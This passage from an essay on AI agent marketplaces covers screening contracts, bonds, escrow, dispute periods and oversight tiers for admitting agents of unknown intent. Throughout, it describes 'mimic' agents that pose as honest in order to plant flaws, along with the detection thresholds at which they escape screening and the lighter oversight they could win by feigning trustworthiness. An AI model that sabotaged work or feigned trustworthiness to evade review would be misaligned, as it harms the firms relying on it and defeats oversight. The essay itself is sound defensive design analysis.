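"Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets" (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) shows how a choice of contracts can reveal what applicants hide. An insurer that can't tell careful customers from risky ones offers full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. Risky customers choose full cover because they expect to claim. Careful customers choose partial cover because the lower price is worth more to them than the extra cover. Each customer's choice shows the insurer which group they belong to, but careful customers go without some cover they would have bought at a price that reflected their low risk.

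The three firms can also offer the newcomer a choice of two contracts. The first lets it submit patches but not release them. The second gives it release rights, provided that it opens its logs and every release waits 60 days for outside review. Suppose these conditions reduce the value of release rights by 5 for either kind of operator, and review catches 90% of planted flaws. Release rights were worth 20 to an honest operator and 50 to a mimic. Under the conditions, they are worth 20 − 5 = 15 to the honest operator and 0.1 × 50 − 5 = 0 to the mimic.

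| Contract | Worth to an honest operator | Worth to a mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 6 | 8 |
| Release rights with open logs and a 60-day wait | 15 | 0 |

The honest operator picks release rights and the mimic picks patches, where it can do less harm. The firms can then tell them apart, and may be tempted to expel everyone who chose patches. But if applicants expect this, a mimic has no reason to choose the patches contract. The firms therefore have to honour that contract even though it attracts the agents they suspect.

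The method fails if the review catches too little. At a detection rate of 70%, release rights are worth 0.3 × 50 − 5 = 10 to the mimic, so it chooses the same contract as the honest operator. Some honest operators will also look like mimics. A hospital, for example, might refuse open logs for its billing agent because they contain patients' records. And since the principal chooses the contract, the choice can't show whether the agent has been hijacked or the model has a hidden fault.

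### How current proposals combine the terms

The framework by Tomašev and colleagues puts several of these terms into one contract. Before work starts, both sides agree on what the agent must deliver, how the customer will check it, how often the agent will report, and what each side owes if it breaks the agreement. The agent's side places a bond in escrow. The contract also protects the agent's side, for example by requiring compensation if the customer cancels.

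The contract treats the work as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period. To challenge, the customer must post a matching bond, which discourages invented complaints. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error found after the period ends still damages the agent's reputation, but the agent keeps its bond.

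A longer dispute period allows a much smaller bond to deter sabotage. Suppose each month brings a 5% chance that someone discovers a planted flaw. A one-month period catches 5% of saboteurs, so deterring a gain of 60 takes a bond of 1,200. A 12-month period catches about 46%, so a bond of about 130 is enough. If tying up 100 for a year costs 4, an honest operator pays 4 to post 1,200 for a month and about 5 to post 130 for a year. The costs are similar, but a new company could raise 130 much more easily.

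Software can hold and release money automatically, but it can't always determine who should receive it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys staking, insurance and dispute procedures for agents, and warns that a blockchain can't establish whether a model reasoned correctly or whether the information it used was true. A panel therefore has to decide whether a flaw was sabotage or a mistake, and if its members are copies of one model, they may all make the same error.

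Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed technical standard for agent escrow. A customer funds a task, an agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the customer. This protects a customer who receives nothing useful. It does much less for the three firms, since withholding a $100 fee would hardly compensate them for a $490,000 flaw.

Reid and colleagues argue that firms should distrust even cooperative strangers, because an adversary can easily manipulate the evidence from its own conduct. Each firm should have a written policy on which strangers its agents may deal with, at what stakes, after what checks, and when they must withdraw. Agents should also decline to move a conversation to a channel the other side proposes.

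An example of an agent negotiating to buy servers illustrates another safeguard. Its principal authorised $20,000 by mistake, then lowered the limit to $10,000 during the talks. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, so it agreed to a price above the new limit. A second check before signing would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the principal time to cancel. The three firms could similarly hold each release for a few days so that a person can stop it.

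This advice partly conflicts with the plan of Tomašev and colleagues, in which untrusted agents face spending caps and compulsory oversight while agents with good reputations work with little intervention. An agent that patiently mimics a trustworthy one benefits from that lighter oversight. Reid and colleagues have the stronger case where one betrayal could be ruinous, while lighter oversight makes more sense for work where any harm would be small or reversible. For instance, a good record could earn the newcomer faster reviews of its date functions but not unsupervised access to payment code.

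Evidence from real use is thin. The framework by Tomašev and colleagues is a proposal, and the support for bonds and gradual stakes comes mostly from theory and from experiments with people. Payment companies have gone furthest. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. Cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, and the merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank can recognise that an agent made them. The launch shows that companies can operate such a scheme, but not how well it stops bad agents.

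### The costs of strictness

Strict terms also turn away good agents. Suppose 950 of a marketplace's 1,000 applicants are good. Its present test passes 95% of good agents and 20% of bad ones, while a stricter test would pass 60% and 4%. The stricter test would keep out eight more bad agents but also about 332 more good ones. If each good agent is worth $10,000, the marketplace would give up about $3.3 million. If each bad agent would cost $490,000, it would save $3.9 million, slightly more than it gives up. But if the marketplace caps the loss from each bad agent at $90,000, the stricter test would save only $720,000 and do more harm than good. A marketplace that limits its exposure can therefore admit more unknown agents.

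Strict entry terms favour established participants. A large company can post a bond of 240 from its reserves, while a new one may have to borrow the money or stay out. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with good reputations attract more work, which improves their reputations further regardless of how well they do it. They suggest that a marketplace might correct this by capping or redistributing whatever has become concentrated. But resetting reputations would also discard real evidence about good agents.

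Customers can suffer too. Tomašev and colleagues worry that poorer users may be unable to afford thorough checking and be left with unverified agents. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and mandatory checks for tasks such as payments and handling health data. The minimum would still raise the price of the cheapest services.

Vetting an agent can also invade privacy, since an examiner who reads everything a personal agent has seen may learn about its owner's health, debts and friendships. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could report on an agent's progress without sharing the raw logs, but that service would still see them. To prevent Sybil attacks, Reid and colleagues propose issuing each person at most one basic credential. Such schemes often depend on state documents, phone numbers or bank cards. This would exclude people who lack them and could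 make anonymous participation harder for people with good reasons to want it, such as whistleblowers.

Whoever sets the terms also gains power over everyone who wants to join. If the fourth firm competes with the other three, they could demand open logs to learn its business methods, or reject its agent on security grounds to keep a rival out. An outsider could hardly tell either move from caution. Publishing the criteria, giving reasons for each refusal and letting an independent panel hear appeals would make such abuse harder, although published criteria also help deceptive agents prepare.

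The terms for admitting an agent of unknown intentions can be light where others can check the results of its work and undo any harm it causes, and should become stricter as either gets harder.

| Kind of collaboration | Evidence to ask for | Limits to set |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting faults or offering suggestions | None about the agent; confirm each report independently | A fixed form, a limit on the number of reports, and no power to change anything |
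| Supplying a component that software can test | Results of tests that the receiving side runs itself | An isolated process with no access to files or the internet |
| Making a single purchase | A signed mandate and a fresh check of the agent's authority | A spending cap, payment in escrow and a cooling-off period |
| Handling confidential data | A principal who can be held liable, and attestation of the software | Only the records needed, no unapproved outside connections, and insurance |
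| Maintaining shared code for months | A record on the same kind of work, and unannounced tests | Independent review, stakes that rise slowly to a fixed ceiling, and a long-lasting bond |
| Releasing software or taking other steps that are hard to reverse | All of the evidence for maintaining code, plus an outside examination of the agent | Human approval, a waiting period and a first release to a few users |
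| Joining a large group of agents | Proof of which agents share a principal or a model, and joint tests | Limits on messages, caps per principal and a way to halt the whole group |
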